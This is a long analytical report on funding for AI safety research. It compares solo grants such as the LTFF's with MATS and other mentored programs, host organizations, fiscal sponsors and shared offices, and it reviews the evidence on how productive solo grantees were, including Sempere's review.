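MATS stopped requiring fellows to bring external funding for its extension some time between September 2024 and March 2025. In the September call for applications, MATS offered a four-month extension and said that acceptance depended largely on mentors' endorsements and external funding. In the March call, it offered an extension of 6 to 12 months, and the deciding factors were the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the Research Plan. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes that year's extension as funded. MATS arranges a stipend, housing and computing for fellows.

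Mentors, reviewers and MATS staff now decide which scholars to support, and the funder decides only how much to give MATS. Previously, an LTFF manager or someone at Open Philanthropy could refuse a particular scholar, even if they rarely overruled a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave $2,321,550 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort alone. Since the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, remains the program's main backer, it probably still pays for many of the people it would have funded individually.

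This affects any attempt to measure the decline of individual grants. A researcher who finished MATS in 2023 might have received an LTFF grant and spent four months at LISA with the same mentor. A similar researcher in 2026 might do much the same with MATS's money. Records would show the first researcher's funding as a grant to an individual, but would include the second's in a grant to an organization. The effect on the LTFF's figures is modest, though, because grants connected to MATS made up only about a tenth of the money on its 2023–2024 list. Routing this support through MATS can't explain why MATS now receives so much more than those grants were worth.

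The program's growth explains more of the increase. The 36 scholars in the 2024 extension did about 144 months of research, at four months each. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows. If three-quarters of them continued, the share MATS gave in January 2026, and each stayed for only six months, that cohort alone would do about 440 months. MATS estimates that the extension now makes up about 60% of all the time researchers spend in the program.

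MATS accepts around 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension. Kidd's similar figure of 81% measures a different decision. Admission to the program is still the main filter.

### What it costs, and the new Residency

The MATS extension pays a stipend of $7,680 a month, which comes to $46,080 over six months or $92,160 over a year, not counting computing and housing. Even the six-month total is well above the average solo grant on the LTFF's 2023–2024 list.

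In late 2024, when MATS was raising money for the following summer, Kidd put the cost of the main program at $35,000 per scholar. For 2026, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure can hardly include the extension, since six months of the stipend alone would exceed it. It fits the terms MATS offered for summer 2026, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which would leave $13,800 for housing, food, travel and staff. The cost has probably risen since, because MATS is offering summer 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, which total $43,200 before other costs.

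In 2019 the LTFF paid Vojtěch Kovařík $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety. Twelve weeks at MATS now cost $40,800 per fellow, around four times as much per month. Wages and rents have risen since then, and a mathematician like Kovařík needs less computing than someone training models. Still, to choose MATS on cost, a funder has to believe that a month there is worth several months of working alone, or that the program launches careers that a solo grant would not.

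Since August 2026, MATS has also taken applications for the Residency, a separate program for people who need less guidance. It will take up to 30 people a year to pursue their own research agendas for 6 to 24 months, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Successful applicants who applied by October 31 for the first intake of 2027 should receive final offers in late December, according to MATS.

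| | Fellowship, Winter 2027 | Extension | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month | $7,680 a month | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits |
| Computing | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical research | Continued support | No preset limit |
| Guidance | A mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager | Usually less contact with the mentor | Advisors, and a review about every 12 weeks |

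MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Residency's three tracks. Bridge is for experienced professionals moving into AI safety and includes help finding a job. Anchor residents get detailed feedback after a year to guide a second year of research. Incubation is for people who may start an organization.

MATS calls the Residency's advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight", and between reviews, residents decide when to show anyone their work. Their freedom is close to what Tegan McCaslin had on her $30,000 grant, but they also have a salary, colleagues and someone else to do the paperwork. The Residency doesn't seem to be a mentored program in the same sense as the fellowship.

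### Other programs

MATS is the largest program of its kind, but funders can also pay for mentoring in other forms, of which Constellation's Astra Fellowship is the most similar to MATS. Astra ran in Berkeley at the same time as MATS in the winter of 2023–24 and paid the same hourly rate, and at least one MATS participant would otherwise have joined it. Former MATS staff have since helped relaunch it. Programs this similar compete for the same mentors, so a second one adds fewer mentored places to the field than it offers, unless it finds new mentors or persuades existing ones to take more people.

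PIBBSS looks for parallels between intelligent behavior in nature and in AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder interested in how AI systems can cooperate, pays for a track within PIBBSS's summer fellowship. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes the foundation's partnerships with both PIBBSS and MATS. Through such partnerships, a small funder can reach new researchers without finding and supervising them itself.

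SPAR is part-time, so participants can get some mentoring without giving up a job or a degree. The AI company Anthropic runs its own fellows program, in which fellows are mentored by a potential employer.

In 2025, Meridian, in Cambridge, England, offered much lighter support: a week of in-person help turning research ideas into grant proposals, timed for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call. Applicants who won grants could then work at Meridian and get help with visas and accommodation. Kidd welcomed the idea but doubted that it would help most MATS alumni. In his experience, limited programming skills and a lack of good publications held them back, not weak proposals. He also thought new researchers needed mentoring throughout a project, not just at the start. The organizers replied that they were planning longer-term mentoring and had moved quickly because others had told them help with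 proposals would be useful.

Kidd and the organizers disagreed about when guidance is worth paying for. A solo grant with a good week of preparation costs far less than a fellowship. That week might provide much of the benefit of a mentor if mentors help mainly by contributing a well-chosen project, but it provides very little if they help by noticing in the sixth week that an experiment isn't working.

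### How mentoring is supposed to help

New researchers have the least to guide them when they choose a problem. Most mentors in MATS's 2023–24 cohort shaped their participants' projects without dictating them, while some assigned topics or offered a list. One participant said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction. But a mentor can also steer several people toward the wrong problem. Interpretability made up 52% of that cohort's presentations, and MATS later decided to reduce its dominance.

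The second benefit is catching mistakes early. A solo researcher may spend months on an approach that someone experienced would quickly abandon. One mentor said that the research manager's weekly meetings had brought up small doubts and problems that the mentor would probably have noticed much later or not at all. This benefit depends on participants admitting that they are stuck. MATS found that they sometimes didn't want to, because their mentor would later decide whether to recommend them. This was one reason MATS gave them a research manager to talk to.

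MATS also supports researchers with deadlines, which don't require anyone to know more than the researcher. Scholars have to decide what to do by the middle of the program, when they write the Research Plan, and have a result to present at the symposium at the end. During the 2024 extension, MATS imposed little formal structure, and scholars relied largely on conference deadlines instead. Some enjoyed the independence and some felt isolated. Scholars later suggested soft deadlines and more regular exchanges with one another. A funder could add deadlines to a solo grant at almost no cost.

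A mentor's reference can help a researcher even if the mentoring did not improve the research. An employer or funder who has never heard of an applicant may trust a mentor who has watched that person work for three months. A program's alumni may therefore win more grants and jobs without having become better researchers. The reference benefits the applicant, and it also benefits the field if the mentor's information leads to better decisions. But part of the gain may come at the expense of equally good people who have no one to vouch for them.

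Mentoring takes time from people who are already good at research. Of the mentors who answered a survey in 2023–24, 74% said that mentoring took time away from projects they would have pursued anyway, and 95% said that one more participant would have slowed their own work. Mentors got some help in return, because many participants worked on their projects. The field gains overall only if participants add more than their mentors give up, and the cost of $40,800 per fellow doesn't include the mentors' lost research.

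In 2021 an AI safety researcher was asked how many people could usefully do alignment research, and answered by a stricter test, how many the LTFF should pay at the margin. The researcher included most people who could get into a machine learning PhD program at any university, and about as many others, such as strong programmers who didn't much like academia, provided they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentors. They wouldn't need to come up with a new approach to the field, because mentors already had useful ideas that would advance faster with ordinary research.

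There weren't enough mentors, and those available spent their time on the strongest candidates. The weakest candidates who would have been worth funding with a mentor didn't get one, so they weren't worth funding. On this argument, whether someone is worth funding can depend on whether a mentor has time for them, so one new mentor can make several more people worth funding.

Money and willing mentors are less scarce now. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied to MATS, which ended up with 57. Good mentors may still be scarce, since MATS judges candidates on their research agenda and experience and may have had good reason to turn many down. In 2021, the researcher hoped the shortage would ease because, within a few years, the ideas that existed mainly in mentors' heads might be written down clearly enough for people to build on them alone. To the extent that this has happened, a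 solo grant is more useful than it was in 2020, when Gleave and Bergal were worrying about mentorship.

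## What does a host organization provide that a grant alone does not?

A host organization can give a researcher a manager, colleagues, a desk, computing power, help with a visa, or a legal entity to receive a grant. Few hosts provide all of these, and normally only employers supervise the research. A funder that moves money from solo researchers to hosts may therefore be paying for close guidance, or only for office space and accounting.

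There are four main arrangements. An employer hires the researcher. A shared research office provides desks to people who have their own funding. A visiting post offers a desk, and often housing, for a fixed number of months. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers a grant for someone else. Terms vary, but they typically look like this:

| | Employer | Shared office | Visiting post | Fiscal sponsor |
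|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of research | A manager | None | None, or light check-ins | None |
| Legal responsibility | The employer | The researcher, or their employer | The researcher, or their employer | Often the sponsor |
| Computing | The employer pays | The researcher's own funding | Usually the researcher's own funding | The researcher's grant |
| Visas | The employer may sponsor one | The researcher arranges it | Guidance or support | The sponsor may help if it employs the researcher |
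| Cost | Salary and overheads | A monthly fee | Usually free to the researcher | About 5–15% of the money |
| When the grant ends | The employer may have other money for the salary | The researcher can stay while they can pay | The post ends on a set date anyway | Pay stops unless the researcher finds another grant |

Someone with a solo grant could be on a fiscal sponsor's payroll and rent a desk in a shared office, but still have nobody to tell them that a research question is a dead end.

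### Fiscal sponsors

Northeastern Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide from a law school clinic, describes the two most common models of fiscal sponsorship in the United States. In the comprehensive model, the project becomes part of the sponsor, and the people working on it become the sponsor's employees. The sponsor takes on full legal and financial liability, has the final say over spending and generally charges 10–15% of donations. In the lighter model, the sponsor accepts donations and passes them to the project under a grant agreement. The project remains separate, is generally responsible for its own legal and financial affairs, and pays 4–9%.

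Ashgro specializes in AI safety, and according to its *FAQs*, an independent technical researcher who has received a grant could be a strong candidate. It generally uses the comprehensive model and charges a fee of 5–10%, which would be $1,700 to $3,400 on the LTFF's average solo grant of about $34,000. In return, Ashgro handles the accounting and the legal and tax compliance. The researcher becomes an employee and pays ordinary income tax on the salary. The arrangement also restricts political work, because a US charity can't support candidates for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation.

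Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that also hosts outside teams, pays the staff, files the tax returns and keeps the books for about 7% of what a project spends. The team does the research, raises the money and recruits. According to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, by Convergence Analysis, a project must spend at least $100,000 a year, which is more than a typical solo grant provides. A project spending $30,000 would bring in only $2,100 in fees, which might not cover the work of hosting it. Researchers have other options, though. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory updated in March 2026, lists at least seven fiscal sponsors, including the AI Alignment Foundation, which also makes grants to independent researchers.

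A sponsor oversees the project mainly to make sure that the money goes to charitable purposes, and it can lose its own tax exemption if it fails to do so. It doesn't need anyone who can judge whether an experiment makes sense. Leaving a sponsor can also be difficult. Under the comprehensive model, the sponsor owns the project's assets, and its own financial troubles could put them at risk, so Northeastern Law advises projects to agree on the terms of separation at the start.

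### Shared offices and visiting posts

Shared offices give researchers people to talk to, whom solo grantees otherwise have to find themselves. Constellation in Berkeley houses more than 25 organizations, LISA plays a similar role in London, and the research nonprofit FAR AI runs FAR Labs in Berkeley. These offices can also bring researchers close to funders. When Open Philanthropy gave $3 million toward Constellation's office in June 2023, some of its own staff were working there, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*.

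Providing a desk costs much less than funding a researcher. LISA charges £450 a month for a hot desk and £648 for dedicated space, with weekday lunches and dinners for another £340. A year at a hot desk costs £5,400, or roughly $7,200, about a fifth of the LTFF's average solo grant. LISA may reduce the price for people who can't afford it. In San Francisco, private offices at Mox start at $3,200 a month for four people. FAR Labs lets visitors work free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover its costs, according to FAR AI's *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*.

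Fees don't always cover the full cost of office space. FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* said the office ran at cost or a slight loss. After its 2023 grant for the office, Open Philanthropy gave Constellation two grants totaling $16.75 million for programs and operating expenses. Those grants also paid for research and workshops, so dividing them by the number of desks would greatly overstate the cost of a desk.

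Solo researchers are a minority in these offices. When FAR Labs began taking open applications, it had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations, and was looking for perhaps a handful of independent researchers. LISA's *Membership overview* lists a visiting membership for individuals, which suits people who mainly work elsewhere, while staff of member organizations can reserve desks with resident privileges. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion. A researcher who depends on such an office has less security than an employee, even if both do the same work.

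Visiting posts cover more expenses but are shorter. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* covers travel, housing, meals and office space for three to six months and gives guidance on visas. It pays no stipend, though Constellation may help people find funding or arrange a paid residency. Fellows must already be working full-time on AI safety but have no mandatory activities. They can stay for at most six months in any two-year period, so a researcher with a one-year grant would need somewhere else to work for at least half the year.

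Constellation also runs the Astra Fellowship, a mentored program in the same building. Fellows receive mentoring, $8,400 a month, and about $15,000 a month for computing, according to the listing *Astra Fellowship*. Grants to Constellation therefore pay both for supervising researchers and for hosting people who have no supervisor there.

### Meridian

Meridian is a shared workspace in Cambridge, England, that also runs programs for researchers. Its grant-writing week in April 2025 had room for about 30 people. Meridian planned for them to spend two days meeting possible collaborators, form teams on the third, and then write, present and revise a proposal. Those who won funding and came back to work there would get research management, administrative support, and help with visas and housing.

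Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the organizers were working on the wrong problem, because a better proposal would not settle where grantees would work, who would give them feedback during the project or who would employ them afterward. He said AI safety offices already seemed to be overflowing. He also thought that, for most researchers and projects, a job at a highly effective organization would do more good than independent research, and he hoped Open Philanthropy would spend more on setting up such organizations. His questions were good ones, although he was running a program that offered much of the support he recommended.

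The organizers replied that Cambridge had plenty of talented people and fewer problems with space than other hubs. They hoped eventually to offer stable, funded visiting posts. Until then, they argued, independent projects would let more people do research while full-time jobs were scarce. In 2020, Gleave had made much the same argument for solo grants.

Meridian now has better answers to Kidd's first two questions. Its *Visiting Researcher* advertises residencies of 3 to 12 months with regular research management meetings, chances to present work and help toward publication. According to an AI-written summary in *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, Meridian also offered to act as fiscal sponsor for its 2026 accelerator week, so that researchers would not need a university or nonprofit sponsor. It automatically considers that week's participants for a residency. But visitors still have to find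 a job or another grant when the residency ends.

In an advertisement, Meridian says visitors report accomplishing more in a few months there than in a year of working independently. The claim is promotional and concerns people who chose to come, though it would be a strong argument for hosts if true. Dan Wilhelm, who visited in autumn 2025, more specifically credited Meridian with useful help on grant writing, finding collaborators and publication.

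For a funder, the host is an extra expense. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* records a September 2024 grant of about $957,080 over three years for staff, office expenses, events and programs. That is about $319,000 a year, or a little more than nine average LTFF solo grants. Meridian does not advertise a stipend for its visiting researchers, so a funder may also have to pay them.

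### Foresight's hubs

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, offers grants and hosting together. Applicants to its 2026 call, which closed on October 31, could request a grant, office space in San Francisco or Berlin, computing, or any combination. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, according to the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. The lower end is about what Tegan McCaslin received from the LTFF in 2019.

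Individuals could apply, but Foresight gave strong priority to people who would work from one of its hubs regularly or for concentrated stretches. It considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases, because it thought the hubs' value came from the people there collaborating. It also preferred projects that relied on AI for much of the work over those with large team budgets.

A Foresight grantee could therefore be one person with no manager, working alongside others in the same position. Grantees can consult the institute's advisors, but nobody has to direct their work. Gleave said in 2020 that roughly this kind of community would make him more excited about long-term independent research. It's too early to judge results from this round, since Foresight expects to spend about three months reviewing applications. The call also covers nanotechnology, brain emulation and other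 science, so not all of the money will go to AI safety.

### Which funders require a host?

Foresight nearly requires a host, citing the quality of the work. Other funders are more open to people working outside one. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call let researchers without an employer ask for a salary, and the Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals.

The strictest requirement for a host organization comes from law and tax. Ashgro explains that some funders, most often private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts through which donors recommend gifts to charities), require their grants to go to public charities. A researcher can meet that requirement by signing up with a fiscal sponsor, without changing how they work. Such a funder could therefore pay an organization and still think that people do their best research alone.

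Administrative requirements can also favor organizations without excluding anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute expects Challenge Fund recipients to report progress against financial and non-financial measures and attend regular progress meetings. A university has staff for some of that work, while a solo researcher has to take time from research to do it or pay a host to do it.

FAR AI's own grants, funded with $12 million from Coefficient Giving, have a different barrier. Independent researchers are eligible, but FAR AI has limited capacity to evaluate proposals, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. The four current grants it lists all went to researchers at universities. Someone without an institution might have trouble getting nominated, even though no rule excludes them.

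### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn made a broader argument for hosts in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, though he acknowledged that being a founder biased him. He argued that independent research was a temporary solution for a small subset of people. Most people with families or established careers wouldn't take the risk, he said, and in his experience women were less willing than men to do so. Many people also preferred working in a team. He thought teams were more productive too, but offered no data.

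Hobbhahn guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure is for people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based these guesses on Apollo's first hiring round and on seeing good candidates turned away elsewhere.

Hobbhahn also wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, or more than triple each year. Gleave had thought that most safety organizations could grow by 10–30% a year while mentoring people properly. Even at 30%, existing organizations would take almost nine years to grow tenfold, so the field needed new employers if Hobbhahn's target was anywhere near right.

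One of Hobbhahn's proposals was a standard grant for groups of up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for roughly 15 to 44 average LTFF solo grants. He thought little other work would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because many of their members would otherwise have had no way to contribute.

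That's plausible for junior staff but less so for founders. One reader suggested that anyone able to start an organization could probably be a manager at an existing one and might do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that existing organizations were hiring too slowly for a new manager to build a team quickly, and that some founders had research plans no existing organization was pursuing. He agreed that joining an organization was normally the better choice, and that it was still better for most people at the time.

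In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was also cautious about funding new organizations. Its only staff member focused mainly on technical safety research said that seed money for new organizations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, often led to complications that career grants did not. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to study or change careers.

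New organizations also need people who can supervise research. Hobbhahn argued that people learn to lead by leading, and that a junior team could spend its first year or so repeating and extending other people's work. This might eventually produce more mentors. Until then, inexperienced researchers in a new organization have colleagues and a payroll, but no more expert guidance than solo grantees who share an office.

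Founders can now get some kinds of support that a grant alone does not provide. A fiscal sponsor can provide the legal entity, and Constellation's *Founders Residency* will give three to six founding teams free desks for six months from January 2027. Constellation will not provide direct funding or fiscal sponsorship, and will probably sponsor visas for only a few people. It expects most teams to have money already and to move out afterward. It thinks founders at this stage need the right people and candid feedback more than they need money.

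Hobbhahn suggested that two to five founders work together for half a year on independent funding before building a full organization. They would expand if they worked well together and found a good research plan, and disband if they didn't. A funder who followed this advice would still need to make small grants to people without an employer, because some of them would go on to found the organizations Hobbhahn wanted.

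## What is known about how productive solo grantees were?

Marius Hobbhahn thought teams were more productive than people working alone, and Adam Gleave had a hunch that most researchers got more done at an organization, but neither had data. In 2021, an outside reviewer looked at 23 of the LTFF's early grants and thought individuals had done better than organizations, but few of those grants were for solo research. Fund managers have since described some grantees' results. No funder has published a systematic comparison of solo researchers with researchers in programs or organizations.

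### Sempere's review

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was exploring how to evaluate more effective altruism projects, and he kept this one quick. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, and mostly didn't contact anyone. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He graded the others like this:

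| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Excluding the six grants with very little information raises the figure to 11 of 17, or 65%. As a share of the money granted, the two figures are 41% and 63%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his counts imply, and found it intuitively disappointing.

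The missing information could change the success rate substantially. If all six of the obscure grants succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Including the five grants that Sempere left out widens the possible range to between 39% and 79%. The obscure grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

Even with complete information, 23 grants would be too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If we treat them as a sample of what a fund like this produces, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 29% to 67%, so a fund with a true rate of 35% or 60% could easily get Sempere's result. For the 17 grants with enough information, the interval runs from 41% to 83%.

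The bigger problem is that most of these grants were not for solo research. Only six of the April 2019 grants were, and none of the small projects from November 2018 were. Sempere didn't publish his grades for individual grantees, so outsiders can't work out a success rate for the solo researchers alone.

He kept the grades private because a bad review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his quick judgments might be wrong. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found the review at least somewhat useful. He published only two assessments, one of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and one of Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community center in Moscow.

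### Success compared with what?

When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. Someone who completed a modest project could therefore get a better grade than someone who fell short of an ambitious goal but did more good.

The two published assessments have this weakness. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when he got $39,000 from the fund, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded the grant more successful than expected, but noted that the videos' value depended mostly on whether they led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which he couldn't measure. He graded Matyuhin's $50,000 grant as successful as expected, partly because Matyuhin reported that it had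 kept the center running until 2020.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the grades. One thought the good results meant the fund wasn't taking enough risks. Another pointed out that, among the grants with enough information, about as many had surprised Sempere by doing well as by doing badly, which suggests the expectations were realistic. This is reassuring about the fund's judgment but provides little information about how much the grantees produced.

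A third reader observed that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total impact, possibly one that Sempere had graded a disappointment. Imagine two funds that each make 17 grants. Eleven of the first fund's grants succeed, each producing one unit of value. Only three of the second fund's grants succeed, but one of them produces 100 units. The second fund has a success rate of 18% instead of 65% but does about nine times as much good. Bergal's case for cheap tests of new people depended on finding a few very productive grantees, so Sempere's percentages can't confirm or refute it.

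### Individuals and organizations

In a reply to readers, Sempere said that individuals had done better than organizations, although there weren't many organizations in the sample. He gave no numbers.

Luck could easily produce such a difference. As a hypothetical example, suppose that five of the 23 grants went to organizations and one of those succeeded, while ten of the 18 grants to individuals did. The success rates would be 20% for organizations and 56% for individuals. But five grants picked at random from the 23 would still have about a 19% chance of including at most one success.

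Selection could also explain the difference. Rebecca Kagan, a later manager of the fund, wrote in a comment on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the managers had little time and relied heavily on their personal networks, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. New organizations with large budgets took longer to assess. If this was also true in 2019, the managers knew more about the individuals they funded than about the organizations, and may have chosen individuals better than organizations.

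Sempere said that most individuals doing research had produced visibly good results. The others seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he acknowledged that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. He had only the fund's write-ups, not the original applications. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place as promised.

Experience was a better guide to success, as grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than the others. A reader who had seen the full private review agreed and said few of the results were surprising. Sempere thought this pointed to a system in which people first work for free to show they can do the work, and get paid later. One drawback is that many good people can't afford to do that.

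This finding supports paying proven researchers, whether or not they have an employer. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, whom Gleave and Bergal most wanted to help, because only one of the grants was for learning new skills.

### Output that is hard to find

Sempere was surprised by how little he could find about many of the grantees, and at first he took this as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. If half of the six obscure grants had succeeded, the overall success rate would be 61% instead of 48%.

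This problem makes it harder to compare individuals with organizations. An organization usually has a website and staff who publicize its work, so a quick search probably understates what individuals have done. But if Sempere left out the obscure grantees and most of them were individuals, he may have compared organizations with only the most visible individuals.

Researchers also differ in where they publish. In 2024, a critic who had looked through the fund's grants complained that independent researchers' proposals had not led to published papers, but gave no count. The only case the critic described in detail was a $100,000 grant to a company for a video game about AI safety, which had produced no visible game after almost two years.

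Counting formal publications would miss a lot of AI safety research, because people often post it online first and sometimes never submit it to a journal. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, for example, worked on a way to steer a language model by changing its internal activity. They had already posted the main results when the LTFF gave them $40,000 to turn the work into academic papers. According to Zhang and colleagues, two preprints had come out by the time of the fund's 2024 report, but neither had appeared in a journal or at a conference.

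In the eleven months to March 2024, 38 of the fund's 141 grantees asked it to withhold their names or to publish nothing about their grants. They received about a quarter of the money. One of them got $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnology. Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the grant, thought it might have been the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year. He and the grantee thought it better not to share all the details, so an outside reviewer would have had to rely on his judgment.

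### What the fund's managers reported

Zhang and colleagues described seven of the 141 grants at length. They chose grants that they found interesting and that covered a wide range of the fund's work, so the seven can't be treated as representative of the rest.

Their best example of independent research was Logan Smith's work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, about $160,000 in all. Smith's team found parts of language models' activity that were easy to interpret, and the AI company Anthropic published similar research around the same time. Zhang thought the work by Anthropic and the independent researchers was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, and believed Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers.

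A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed with this account. The researcher thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to make the method worth pursuing. Zhang found the objection plausible but said he lacked the expertise to settle it. So experts can disagree about the value of a solo project even when its results are public. The independent project was also not purely solo, because the paper's first author, Hoagy Cunningham, had worked on it at MATS.

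Joshua Clymer received a far smaller grant, $1,500 for computing on his first technical project, which tested whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. Clymer and his coauthors found that the models often didn't, and published a paper and a benchmark that others could use.

Miles's later record shows that a grade can depend heavily on when it is given. Sempere placed him in the top category in 2021. By the time of the fund's 2024 report, Miles had gone about a year without releasing a video, then released a long one. The managers were still happy with his work overall and had given him another $121,575.

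When she stepped down as the fund's chair in 2023, Bergal listed the grantees who stood out to her as great. The public grantees on her list were the prediction platform Manifold Markets, a podcast, Miles, a forecasting tournament, David Krueger, Vanessa Kosoy and SERI MATS. Of these, only Kosoy fits the description of a solo researcher reasonably well, and MIRI was paying half the stipend. Bergal didn't explain how she chose the grantees or give any measure of their results. She still thought funding individuals had been an important part of the fund's work.

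### What renewals reveal

Repeat grants offer more evidence, because the fund's managers looked closely at past work when someone reapplied. John Wentworth is the clearest case. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports a $35,000 grant for him to test whether different intelligent systems tend to learn the same basic concepts. Four managers gave the application the highest possible score, and the write-up credited him with a huge amount of good work that had influenced top researchers. Later that year, a manager who had been consistently impressed by him recommended another $50,000 for open-ended research, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021). The fund granted him $200,000 for 2024.

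Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alex Turner's research even though he was skeptical of the directions Turner had chosen. He wrote in Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought unpromising. Habryka's skepticism gives his praise some weight, but Turner hadn't done all of the work alone, since he had spent part of this time as a doctoral student and part on a research fellowship.

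Other renewals were based less on the research itself. Habryka had read little of Kosoy's main research when he recommended $100,000 for it. The work was very technical, and he had found nobody who could explain it fairly simply. He relied on good references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

Renewal records also leave out many grantees. A grantee may not reapply after giving up on research or after getting a job at a good organization. Leaving independent research can be a success for someone who used a grant as a bridge to other work. Jay Bailey, for example, received $79,120 from the LTFF in 2022. Five months after getting a grant from the fund to learn about AI alignment, Bailey had an invitation to join MATS.

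Some managers still expected researchers to do better at organizations. Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom's independent research on how a type of AI model makes decisions, but urged Bloom to apply for jobs as well. Larsen thought working at an organization was generally more productive, but gave no data. Bloom later won more funding, Anthropic mentioned him in a research update, and the LTFF later paid for Bailey to work on the same project. Bloom might have done even better at an organization, so this record doesn't refute Larsen's view.

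The managers also had mixed impressions of how hard grantees worked. Habryka worried that high stipends would attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. Another manager said in 2024 that grantees, including those whose projects had failed, seemed overworked compared with people in similar jobs.

### The evaluations that are missing

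Giving What We Can, an organization that advises donors, recommended the LTFF in 2023 because of how the fund chose grantees, not because of what the grantees later produced. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the fund had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. The assessors wanted faster decisions and better records of the managers' reasoning. They spent about ten working days on each organization they assessed that year, including planning and discussion.

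The fund itself had more information, because grantees sent it progress reports every six months. In 2023, a reader of the April report asked how many people who had received grants to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that nothing was public, but informal internal checks suggested these grants were often pretty useful. The manager hoped to have better data to share within months and wanted outsiders to help with the evaluation to reduce bias. Another commenter said grantmakers would be extremely interested in such data, and the success rate would affect how readily the commenter recommended independent research.

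In 2024, a manager said the LTFF had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. The manager said trying again should be a priority for the second half of that year. EA Funds cited no such evaluation when it announced the LTFF's closure in 2026.

Outside evaluation could have been affordable. One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that a fund spend around 2% of its money on it, or about $700,000 over the LTFF's lifetime. Evaluators could have used the fund's records to test, for example, how well the managers' scores predicted results. The managers calculated that the higher bar they adopted in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. If those grantees did as well as the others, the scores were a poor guide.

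An evaluator could also follow up on the 2023–2024 grants and compare the 53 for solo work with the 17 for individuals who had a named supervisor, university or host. All of these people had passed the same fund's review, so the comparison would be fairer than one between LTFF grantees and the staff of a leading lab. The evaluator would still have to account for selection effects, because good researchers may find it easier to get a supervisor.

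Evaluations of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may come sooner. The fund has agreed to an assessment in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Lundin expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do very well. Lundin has also promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. These are to break down grants by subject, size and impact, but Lundin did not mention separating solo grantees from others.

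## Do researchers in mentored programs do better than they would alone?

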